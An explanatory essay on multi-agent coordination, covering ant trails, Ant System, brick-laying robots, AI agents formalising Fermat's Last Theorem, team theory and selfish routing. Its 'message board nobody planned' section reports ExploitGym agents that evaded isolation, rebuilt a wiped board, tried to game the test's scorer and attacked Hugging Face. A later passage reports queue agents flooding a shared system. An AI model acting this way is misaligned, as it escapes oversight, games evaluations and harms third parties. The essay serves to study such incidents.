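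Ants can also find short paths in ways other than trail-following. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, settles on the shorter of two paths mainly because some ants turn round partway. Marking the path in both directions contributed much less.

Ants can also abandon an established trail. *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* reports field experiments with Argentine ants, the species from the bridge experiments. The ants formed trails to sugar solution at the ends of two bridges at least seven metres apart. When researchers replaced the sugar on one bridge with a sweet solution containing boric acid, which is toxic to ants, the ants abandoned that trail. So a colony can give up a path that harms it, even though it may stay on one that is merely too long.

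### The same rules as an algorithm

Computer scientists turned the ants' behaviour into an algorithm called Ant System in the early 1990s. They first applied it to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city in a set once and returns to the start. Simulated ants build tours by moving from city to city, and the program repeats three steps.

1. **Deposit.** An ant that has finished a tour of length *L* adds *Q*/*L* units of pheromone to every link it used, where *Q* is a constant. Shorter tours therefore leave stronger trails.
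2. **Follow.** An ant choosing its next city picks each unvisited one with a probability proportional to τ^α × (1/*d*)^β, where τ is the pheromone on the link and *d* is its length. The exponents α and β set how much the ant relies on the trail and how much on distance.
3. **Evaporate.** After each round, the program removes a fixed fraction of the old pheromone, then adds the new deposits.

An example shows how these steps favour a shorter route. Suppose that each round 100 ants choose between two routes, one twice as long as the other, in proportion to the strength of each route's trail. Each ant leaves 2 units of pheromone on the short route or 1 on the long one, and half the old pheromone evaporates every round. If both trails start at 100 units, the averages change as follows.

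| Round | Trail on short route | Trail on long route | Ants taking short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 195 | 90 | 68 |
| 4 | 234 | 77 | 75 |
| 5 | 268 | 63 | 81 |
| 6 | 296 | 50 | 85 |

Now suppose the long route opens first. Its trail levels off at 200 units, because 100 units evaporate each round and 100 ants lay 100 more. Then the short route opens with a faint trail of 2 units. If ants follow the trails strictly in proportion to their strength, about one ant in a hundred takes the short route and adds 2 units, while 1 of the original 2 evaporates. The faint trail grows from 2 units to 3, then by about half in each of the next few rounds, and eventually the short route wins.

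If the ants instead respond to the square of the trail's strength, only about one in ten thousand tries the short route. The trail on that route then evaporates faster than the ants renew it, and the colony stays on the long route. When members of a group more strongly prefer the most popular option, they agree sooner but find it harder to correct an early mistake.

The designers of Ant System faced the same trade-off. When the simulated ants ignored distance and followed only pheromone, they all ended up repeating the same second-rate tour. The program also performed badly without evaporation, because the earliest trails persisted and these mostly reflect random exploration. The best settings in the tests that Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz summarise were α = 1, β = 5 and 50% evaporation per round. With these, Ant System did about as well as other general-purpose search methods, but worse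 than specialised methods for the travelling salesman problem.

Later versions can include a central component, which the designers call a "daemon". For example, it can compare all the ants' tours and put extra pheromone on the best one. No single ant could do this, because each ant has information only about its own tour. The ants still choose their own routes, but the daemon uses information about the whole group to influence those choices.

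### Robots that build from a plan

Termites build whatever their inherited rules produce, but an engineer usually wants a particular structure and has to work backwards from it to find rules that will produce it. Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal did this at Harvard University in 2014 for a small team of climbing robots that build with bricks.

A person specifies the finished structure, and a program called a compiler works out one-way routes across it and rules for when a robot may add a brick. The robots follow these rules without a central controller and don't send each other messages. They sense only the bricks and robots near them, and learn what other robots have done by finding the bricks those robots left.

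The compiler has to account for the robots' physical limits. They can climb only one brick's height at a time, and they cannot fit a brick into a gap between two others. If two robots started a row from opposite ends, each placement might seem sensible locally, but the row could end up with a one-brick gap that neither robot could fill. The compiled rules prevent this by giving the row a direction, so that a robot adds a brick only after the earlier ones are in place. A robot can then decide correctly by checking a few neighbouring bricks, because the compiler has already ruled out the sequences that lead to a dead end.

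This system is designed centrally but runs without central control. A person chose the goal the robots share, but nobody decides which robot places which brick. If one robot breaks down, the others can carry on with the same rules. But the compiler can find suitable rules only for structures the robots can build, and the robots cannot tell if the person asked for the wrong structure.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

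Traces can hold much more information when the agents can read. An ant's trail indicates only that other ants came this way, but an AI agent can leave a note describing what it tried, why it failed and what should happen next. Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem show how much a large team can depend on such a record. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The agents had to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

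Anthropic published the first proof in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began on 7 August and took about eleven days. In earlier failed attempts, agents that had lost track of the project were much like the mud wasp, which could see the piece in front of it but not which stages were complete.

The shared graph on the Prove2Me platform records which statements have been proved and which are still open. Suppose an agent cannot prove statement T directly, but can show that T follows from two simpler statements, A and B. It records this in the graph, and A and B appear as open problems that any agent can take. Once both have proofs, T is proved too, and whatever depends on T can use it. Each statement has its own file, which the computer can check separately, so many agents can work at once without editing the same text. Agents can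 also search the graph in ordinary language for results they might reuse.

The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in this way. DAPLab puts the finished proof at 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

Mathematics suits this method particularly well because Lean rejects any proof with a gap in it, so no number of agents can get a false lemma accepted in the way that ants can reinforce a bad path. Agents can still waste effort on true statements that turn out to be useless. It is also hard to say how much the graph itself contributed to the success, since the evidence comes from earlier failed attempts without it rather than from a controlled comparison.

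In November, Anthropic repeated the proof without Prove2Me. Martin and colleagues gave the lead agent and each of its 999 helpers a separate virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents shared their work through a code repository and an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded what they had finished.

If 1,000 agents each picked one of 1,000 open tasks at random, on average about 368 tasks would get no agent, and the same number of agents would be repeating another agent's work. A shared list of claims lets each agent see which tasks are taken before it starts. The database also has to handle two agents claiming the same task at almost the same moment, which is one reason the developers chose a system built for many simultaneous writers.

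Three things were central to the November run from the start: the goal, the list of 60 statements (the theorem and 59 milestones towards it), and the roles of lead and helper. The developers told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear.

The developers also supplied the definitions used in the statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof, and 47 lemmas that the earlier run had proved. During the run, the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, and a grader checked the proofs that agents submitted. The agents decided everything else, including how to prove each statement and organise the database.

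| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Who split the problem | Any agent, with some direction from a researcher | The lead agent |
| Main shared record | Graph of statements | General-purpose database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About one-seventh as long |

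The November team used a newer model and had 47 useful lemmas from the start, so this table is not a fair test of a graph against a lead agent. The November run took about a ninth of the time but a third of the tokens, so part of the gain in speed came from having more agents working at once. The run does show that capable agents can keep track of a very large project with general-purpose tools, if they have somewhere to record who is doing what.

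### The message board nobody planned

Agents can also create a shared record that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them formed a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

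The agents' habit of collaborating through shared infrastructure started with something close to stigmergy in Grassé's sense. OpenAI found that during training, agents had sometimes left notes there as a memory aid or to test how a system worked. Other agents found these notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began using the same place to collaborate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes it grew out of training with an authorised collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful.

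OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July when it replaced the software that held it. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know the board existed. Two days later, the agents had another one. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that clearing a board like this may favour the most persistent groups. The research model behind most of the activity had trained while an earlier board was in use, so wiping the messages did not remove what it had learned about looking for other agents.

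The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of them were stuck too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks, but being stuck gave them the common aim of finding a way to pass the test without solving the tasks as intended.

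#### Who organised whom

Leaders emerged quickly. The next morning, PHASEONE10841 met an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and handed over its notes. This successor gave out hundreds of assignments and named "owners" for projects. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor made about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

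The system did not stay purely self-organising for long, because one agent began steering much of the group towards a goal. Nobody outside the group had appointed a lead agent, and this one could not force the others to obey. Most assignments still came from elsewhere.

Some agents gave up their own interests for the group, which traders in a market would have no reason to do. The successor asked certain agents to act as recruiters, who looked for others that were running out of budget and urged them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. The results were useful only to the agents that remained. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant, but gave in after others pressed it.

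The attack on Hugging Face had other organisers. It grew out of a search for information about how the test was scored. On 11 July, one agent posted a breakthrough and another reproduced it. Hundreds of agents then left their other projects to join. Several agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, began coordinating the work and assigned others to "lanes", or separate lines of work. The successor sent some assignments too, but seems to have lost interest when the results didn't help with its own plans.

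Participation among agents active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, using categories that could overlap. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators had little time to check these labels, so some may be wrong, but they suggest that most agents joined because of what they read on the board, without being ordered to.

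Reading that others had already joined also made it easier to justify joining. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the others' example changed their behaviour. If it did, the process would resemble a pheromone trail, since each new participant would leave more messages for the next agent to find.

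#### Rules the agents made for themselves

The agents invented rules as problems came up. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to halt work. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody posted to it. About five hours later, another agent that had run into trouble with the crowded main list independently came up with the same idea, and other agents copied it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted keys for checking signatures.

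These rules sometimes worked well. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate with a backup copy announced a countdown to taking over. No one vetoed this, so the teammate took over, and the owner thanked it on returning. Another agent asked the board whether it could email a stranger to ask for access to some data. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person into granting access, and the first agent complied.

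In other cases, the rules had no practical effect. One agent invited vetoes on a risky proposal but allowed only about 40 seconds for them, then went ahead when none arrived. Another put a HOLD on shared work and found that somebody had changed it anyway. A rule that relies on agents reading a message works only if they have time to read it and choose to obey.

The group also depended on its coordinators more than its origins would suggest. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity related to Hugging Face then fell sharply, though the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer may also have contributed.

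A false belief wasted more of the agents' effort than any other failure. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required without solving the tasks. But from reading the paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. Most of the group's later work, including the attack, was aimed at getting round this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had. Sharing information let them make progress that none of them would have made alone, but it also spread the mistake to newcomers, who joined projects built on it.

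## Shared goals with separate information

Agents can fail to coordinate because they want different things or because they know different things. In the 1950s the economist Jacob Marschak began a theory of groups in which only the knowledge differs. He and Roy Radner developed it into a book, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs, who control different decisions and may have different information. Team members have no reason to hide or distort what they know, as agents with opposed interests would. If a team falls short of the full-information optimum, either its members don't know enough about each other's situations or they follow poor rules.

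### Observations, rules and a common payoff

Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, sets out the mathematics compactly. Let *s* be the state of the world, which occurs with probability *P*(*s*). Member *i* observes only η*ᵢ*(*s*), the part of the state that reaches them. Their decision rule δ*ᵢ* gives an action for every observation they might make. The whole team receives one payoff *u*, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions. The problem is to choose the rules that maximise the expected payoff,

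Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*s*, δ₁(η₁(*s*)), …, δ*ₙ*(η*ₙ*(*s*))).

The members settle their rules before they observe anything, and then each applies their own.

Once we know who observes what, we can work out the best payoff the team can expect. A message raises that payoff if it lets one member act on something another has seen. The increase is the message's value, and the message is worth sending if this value outweighs the time, money or computation it takes. With the best rules the value is never negative, because members can ignore a message that doesn't help, though real people and AI agents may fail to do so.

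### Two agents and one machine

Suppose agents A and B share a machine that can run one job an hour. Each has a job with probability *p*, independently of the other, and can't see whether the other has one. If both start a job, the jobs collide and the machine produces nothing.

With messages, the team finishes a job unless neither agent has one, so its expected output is 1 − (1 − *p*)². This takes only one message, in which A tells B whether it has a job. B then uses the machine only if A doesn't need it.

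Without messages, both agents could use the machine whenever they have a job. The team then succeeds only when exactly one of them has a job, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Alternatively, one agent could always stay out, and the team would succeed with probability *p*.

| *p* | With messages | No messages, both act | No messages, one stays out | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
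| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The message is most valuable at *p* = 0.5, when each agent is least certain what the other has. When jobs are rare, collisions are also rare, and the agents lose little by ignoring each other. When jobs are common, they do best by reserving the machine for one agent, which will usually have a job to run. If sending the message meant losing a tenth of a job, it would be worth sending at 0.5 and 0.8 but not at 0.2.

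Reserving the machine requires a prior agreement about which agent stays out. Suppose A and B are copies of one AI model with identical instructions and nothing to tell them apart, so they have to follow the same rule. If each uses the machine with probability *a* when it has a job, the expected output is 2*pa* − 2*p*²*a*². At *p* = 0.8, the highest possible output is 0.5, reached when *a* = 0.625. Giving the agents different roles beforehand raises the output to 0.8, although neither learns anything about the other's job.

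### Rules that no member can improve alone

A designer may have to compare every combination of rules to be sure of finding the best one. It is much easier to check whether any one member could improve the team's result by changing only their own rule. If no member could, Varaiya calls the combination "person-by-person satisfactory". The best combination always meets this condition, but very poor ones can too.

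Suppose A and B are writing two parts of a program that exchange data, and each has to choose a format. The team's payoffs are as follows.

| | B uses the new format | B uses the old format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the new format | 10 | 0 |
| A uses the old format | 0 | 1 |

If both agents use the old format, one that switches alone reduces the payoff from 1 to 0. The team can therefore stay at a tenth of its best result even though both agents want the same thing and know the table. To switch together, they need a message, a prior agreement or somebody who chooses for both.

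The shared machine can produce the same trap. Suppose A has a job 90% of the time and B has one 60% of the time, but the team has reserved the machine for B, so output is 0.6. If A starts using the machine too, output falls to 0.42, and if B stops, it falls to zero. Neither agent can raise output alone, yet reserving the machine for A would give 0.9.

Varaiya notes that the check is reliable when the payoff satisfies certain convexity and smoothness conditions. Roughly, the payoff has to form a single smooth hill, so that if no member can raise it by changing only their own action, the team must be at the top. A single hill isn't enough without smoothness. If A makes left shoes, B makes right shoes and the payoff is the number of pairs, there is no separate lower peak, but when each has made three shoes, neither can add a pair by making a fourth unless the other does too.

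Good rules are also simple in one important case. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Radner's proof that if all the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and costs are quadratic, some set of linear rules is optimal. Each member's action is a weighted sum of what they observe, plus a constant. In general the problem is NP-hard even when each member acts only once, so no known method solves every case quickly.

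### When an action is also a message

Radner's result assumes that no member's action affects what another member observes. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that without this assumption, linear rules are not always the best, even in a team of two.

His problem can be pictured as Ana and Ben trying to move a cart along a track to a mark. The cart's starting position is random, following a bell curve centred on the mark with a standard deviation of 5. Ana sees exactly where the cart is, but moving it adds a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the distance she moves it. Ben then reads its new position with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and he can move it any distance without penalty. The team's total penalty is Ana's penalty plus the square of the cart's final distance from the mark. If Ana could tell Ben the exact position, he could move the cart to the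 mark himself and the total penalty would be zero.

But they can't talk. If Ana moves the cart all the way herself, the average cost is 1. If she leaves it alone and Ben corrects for most of what he reads, the average is about 0.96, and no other pair of linear rules does noticeably better.

But suppose Ana moves the cart to 4 units from the mark, on the side where it started. Her average penalty is about 0.36. Ben now knows that the cart is at one of two points, eight units apart, and his reading almost always shows which one. He moves it 4 units back toward the mark, and the average total penalty is about 0.37.

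Ana's move therefore both changes the cart's position and lets Ben identify the new position despite his poor eyesight. This is close to stigmergy, except that Ana chooses her action partly for the trace it will leave. An agent makes the same kind of trade when it spends extra time arranging its files predictably so that the next agent can find them.

In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) worked out when linear rules are best. They are always best if the standard deviation of the starting position is no more than half that of Ben's error. If the starting position has a standard deviation of 5, they are best only when Ana's penalty is at least about 3.9 times the squared distance, nearly a hundred times the penalty in the example. A penalty that large outweighs the benefit of signalling by moving the cart.

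Below that boundary, Ana's best rule is very complicated. Lu and Li proved that it lies outside a broad class of well-behaved functions, which includes every function that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can define. This excludes a simple exact answer, but not a good approximate one. Lu and Li cite Grover, Park and Sahai, who found strategies whose cost stays within a constant factor of the lowest possible, whatever the costs and uncertainties. Linear rules have no such guarantee. Mitter and Sahai showed that rules like Ana's, which move the cart to one of a few fixed points, can beat the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

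Linear rules become optimal again if the team's information is "nested", meaning that each member knows everything observed by the members whose actions affect what that member observes. Varaiya credits this result to Ho and Chu. A complete handover note makes information nested, because the next worker doesn't have to infer from the state of the work what the previous one knew.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

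Ana and Ben each act once, but most teams act repeatedly and learn more as they go. Researchers usually model this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) gives the standard definition. The world has a state that the agents may not be able to see. At each step, every agent chooses an action using only its own history of actions and observations. The state and the agents' combined actions determine the team's shared reward and the probability of each next state. Each agent then receives its own observation, and the process repeats for a fixed number of steps.

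A plan has to specify an action for every history an agent might have. Even with two agents, two possible actions and two possible observations, the number of plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps.

| Steps | Histories each agent must plan for | Plans for one agent | Plans for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
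| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Separate information makes planning harder because the best action for agent A depends on what agent B will do in every situation B might be in, and vice versa. A planner for the two agents therefore can't start at the last step and work backwards, picking the best action for each history in turn. A central controller that received both agents' observations could plan this way, even though it would have more plans to choose from, so the number of plans alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

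*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) made the difference precise. With two or more agents, deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected reward is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case of the problem in polynomial time, and this doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. An exact method probably needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. For a single controller with incomplete information, exponential time is enough.

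The proof uses the puzzle of filling an enormous grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles always match. Bernstein and his co-authors turned this into a problem for two agents. Each agent learns the coordinates of one square, a digit at a time, and names a tile for it without knowing which square the other agent received. The agents are penalised if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't match for neighbouring squares. They can be certain of avoiding a penalty only if both have worked out the same valid tiling of the whole grid beforehand. A few digits are enough to identify a square in an enormous grid, so a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan.

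This result covers exact solutions to the hardest cases. It doesn't show how common such cases are in practice, or whether simple methods usually find plans that are nearly as good. It also doesn't straightforwardly support central control, because a central controller has the easier planning problem only if it receives everyone's observations, and collecting them takes messages and often several layers of managers.

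Some problems are also easier because of their structure. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers agents whose observations together reveal the full state. If no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe, the planning problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time.

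Computer scientists who build such teams have often found that coordination takes less communication than the theory might suggest. Lesser and Corkill, in *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations*, describe work by Xuan and colleagues, who started from the best central plan, in which every agent reports its state at every step, and found that many of the reports were unnecessary. When they also let agents guess what their partners were probably doing, they eliminated much of the remaining communication and lost only a little performance. For another class of problems that seemed to need messages, Mostafa had trouble finding any examples in which the best strategy used them. Lesser and Corkill acknowledge that nobody has a general theory of why this works, so a designer can't tell in advance which teams will do well with few messages.

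Agents can also learn to judge the value of a message. Amato describes Variance Based Control, a method in which an agent asks for information only when its two best actions look about equally good. The other agents reply only if their answer would affect that comparison.

### Training together and acting apart

Because exact plans are so hard to find, developers usually train agents to find good ones. The most common approach is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, an algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, and sometimes the hidden state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato traces the idea back to team theory, where it was natural to work out a solution for the whole team and then give each member their part.

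In one common version, a program called a critic estimates how much reward the team can still expect. Suppose it estimates 5. The agents act, the team receives a reward of 1, and the critic now estimates that another 5.5 is to come. The total is 1.5 higher than the first estimate, so training makes each agent more likely to choose the same action in similar situations. When training ends, the developers remove the critic.

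This is central design without central control. Like the compiler that worked out rules for the brick-laying robots, the trainer works out rules for the agents, but it does so by trial and error. It can teach A to use the shared machine and B to stay out, and after that nobody has to approve each job.

Central training doesn't reliably produce the best rules, though. Amato reports that under mild assumptions, learning with a central critic is theoretically equivalent to letting each agent learn on its own from the team's reward. In experiments the two often perform similarly, and the central critic is sometimes worse because it has too much information to process. Both methods also improve the agents' rules in small steps, so a pair of agents that starts out nearly always choosing the old data format can learn to choose it every time, since an agent that tries the new one usually gets no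 reward.

#### Language models as team members

Limiting what each language-model agent reads also saves computation and context space. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) argues that central training suits these agents for this reason. During training, a critic with the full transcript can detect patterns that no single agent would notice, such as repeated reviews that add nothing, or a planner creating tasks that nobody finishes. When the team is running, each agent needs only the piece it is working on, a short summary of the others' work and some recent history.

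Without joint training, language models seem to have particular trouble when teammates see different things. Agashe and colleagues, whose results Amato summarises, tested them on two cooperative games. In Overcooked, a cooking game in which players see the whole kitchen, the models did about as well as agents trained for the game. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, the models scored about half as high as the strongest trained agents. The games differ in other ways too, so hidden information may not explain the whole gap.

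Sun and colleagues changed Overcooked so that each agent could reach only part of the kitchen and only one knew the recipe. The models were better at responding to requests for help than at making them. To ask for help, an agent has to work out that its partner knows something it doesn't or can do something it can't.

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) compared trained and untrained pairs of agents on six tasks. In one, the agents built a bridge in Minecraft from opposite sides of a gap, without knowing at first which supports were safe. In another, one agent could read a set of files and the other could change them. The table gives success rates, except for the two web searches, where it shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

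| Task | One agent, trained | Two agents, untrained | Two agents, trained | Two agents, trained with beliefs | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 70.1% | 0% | 78.4% | 92.8% | 7 |
| Building a bridge | 30.1% | 0% | 80.6% | 94.4% | 3 |
| Web search in several languages | 51.9% | 37.3% | 45.1% | 53.2% | 30 |
| Web search across several sources | 19.7% | 18.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 15 |
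| Using a phone's tools | 55.8% | 33.0% | 59.2% | 77.5% | 15 |
| Reorganising files | 66.9% | 25.3% | 58.9% | 73.0% | 13 |

The figures for the untrained pair come from the better of two ways of organising it. Even so, the pair beat a single untrained agent on only one task, the search across several sources, so telling the agents to cooperate was clearly not enough here.

Ordinary joint training helped the pair a great deal, but they still did worse than a single trained agent on two tasks. The pair is at a disadvantage in reorganising files because the agent that edits can't see them, so it has to wait for its partner to find each one and send the location. The work is mostly sequential, and a single agent avoids these handovers.

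In the version with beliefs, each agent also keeps updating an estimate of the state of the task and of what its partner will do next. During training, the algorithm compares these estimates with the truth, which the agents can't see. After training, each agent relies on its own estimates. This version did best on all six tasks. Its largest gain over ordinary joint training was on the phone task, where one agent has to keep track of which facts the other still needs. The method also gives the agents structured information, which may explain part of the improvement. The tests used only two agents and between 3 and 30 cases per task, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger test.

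Training can also reward agents for both their own work and the team's result. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models in *Stronger-MAS*. When one agent wrote code and another wrote tests for it, both earned credit if the final program worked. The tester also earned credit for tests that a known correct program passed, so it could still earn some if the coder's program failed. On planning tasks with many steps, trained teams succeeded 96.0% to 99.5% of the time, compared with 14% to 47% for a single trained agent. Average gains were much smaller in coding (about 4 to 8 percentage points) and mathematics (about 9 to 18).

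However, each agent in these teams received a summary of the shared history, so its information was less separate than in Chen and colleagues' tasks. The planning results are good evidence for training agents in different roles, but they don't measure how well training makes up for what a teammate can't see.

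## Conflicting goals: what is lost and which rules recover it

The team members in the previous section shared a goal and went wrong only because they had different information. Drivers on a congested road can do badly even when they all have the same information, because each cares about their own journey. The same is true of AI agents that work for different people but share a budget.

### Two roads

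*Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) introduces the subject with a choice between two roads that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from one town to another. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so half an hour with 500 drivers and an hour with all 1,000.

The short road is never slower than the long one, so everybody takes it, and they spend 1,000 hours driving in total. If 500 of them took the long road instead, they would spend an hour each and the other 500 would spend half an hour each, for a total of 750 hours. Nobody would have a longer journey than before. This is also the best possible split, because the total in thousands of hours is *x*² + (1 − *x*), which is lowest at *x* = 1/2. But the split doesn't last, because a driver on the long road can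 save almost half an hour by switching.

The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst stable outcome under self-interested choice, divided by the lowest possible total cost. An outcome is stable if no agent can do better by changing only its own choice, and game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. Here the two costs are 1 and 3/4, so the ratio is 4/3. The ratio compares only totals and doesn't show how the cost is divided among agents.

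Adding a road can lengthen everyone's journey. In a simple version of an example that Dietrich Braess published in 1968, drivers choose between two routes. Each has one stretch that takes an hour and one that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it, and the two routes have these stretches in opposite orders. Drivers split evenly, so everyone's journey takes an hour and a half. A new link between the midpoints, which takes no time to cross, then lets drivers use both *x* stretches and skip both fixed ones. All of them do so, and everyone's journey takes two hours. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, though all of them would gain if the link closed.

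### How bad it can get

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 in a network of any size if each road's delay is a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Pigou's two-road example reaches this limit.

A short proof, simpler than their original, goes as follows. Let a road's delay be *af* + *b*, where *f* is its traffic when drivers choose for themselves and *g* is its traffic under the best plan. Selfish drivers are already on the quickest routes at the current delays. If the delays stayed fixed, moving drivers to the best plan's routes could not save any time, so

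Σ (*af* + *b*)*f* ≤ Σ (*af* + *b*)*g* = Σ (*ag* + *b*)*g* + Σ *a*(*f* − *g*)*g*.

The left side is the selfish total, and the first sum on the far right is the lowest possible total. Since (*f* − *g*)*g* is never more than *f*²/4, the last sum is at most a quarter of the selfish total. Three quarters of the selfish total is therefore at most the lowest possible total, so the selfish total is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total.

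The bound depends on delays rising steadily. Suppose the short road takes *x*ᵖ hours, with *p* large, so it stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows abruptly. Everyone still takes it and spends an hour, but the average trip would be much shorter under the best plan.

| Delay on the short road | Drivers the best plan sends the long way | Average time under the best plan | Price of anarchy |
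|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 50% | 0.75 hours | 1.33 |
| *x*⁴ | 33% | 0.47 hours | 2.15 |
| *x*¹⁰ | 21% | 0.28 hours | 3.5 |
| *x*¹⁰⁰ | 4.5% | 0.05 hours | 18 |

The ratio rises without limit as *p* grows. Computer networks often behave more like the bottom of this table than the top, because delays in a queue rise sharply as it nears capacity. The 4/3 bound also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. With a few large agents that cannot split their traffic between routes, the worst ratio is higher even when delays rise steadily. It is 2.5 if the agents are all the same size.

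Anthropic saw something like this when it asked AI agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Requesting more often presumably helps the agent that does it, while other agents bear most of the harm.

Roughgarden and Tardos also showed that, whenever delays rise with traffic, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than a perfect planner would need to move twice as many drivers. Roughgarden applies this to a standard model of queues, where doubling the capacity of every link and leaving drivers selfish does at least as well as routing all the traffic perfectly on the original network. If capacity is cheap, a designer may not need to fix the agents' incentives.

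### Charging for the harm

Pigou's remedy was a tax. When 500 drivers are on the short road, one more driver delays each of them by a thousandth of an hour, or half an hour in total. Drivers choosing a road ignore this delay to others, which is an externality. If drivers value their time at $20 an hour, a $10 toll on the short road charges each of them for the delay they cause. Half an hour on the short road plus the toll is then equivalent to an hour on the long road, so the even split becomes stable.

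In general, the toll on a road is its traffic multiplied by the extra delay that one more driver causes each of the others, both measured at the best split. Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten proved that tolls set this way make the best traffic pattern stable in any network.

The drivers gain nothing from the toll unless the revenue is returned to them. They save 250 hours, worth $5,000, but 500 of them pay $10 each, for a total of $5,000. Refunding $5 to each driver would leave them all better off than before the toll.

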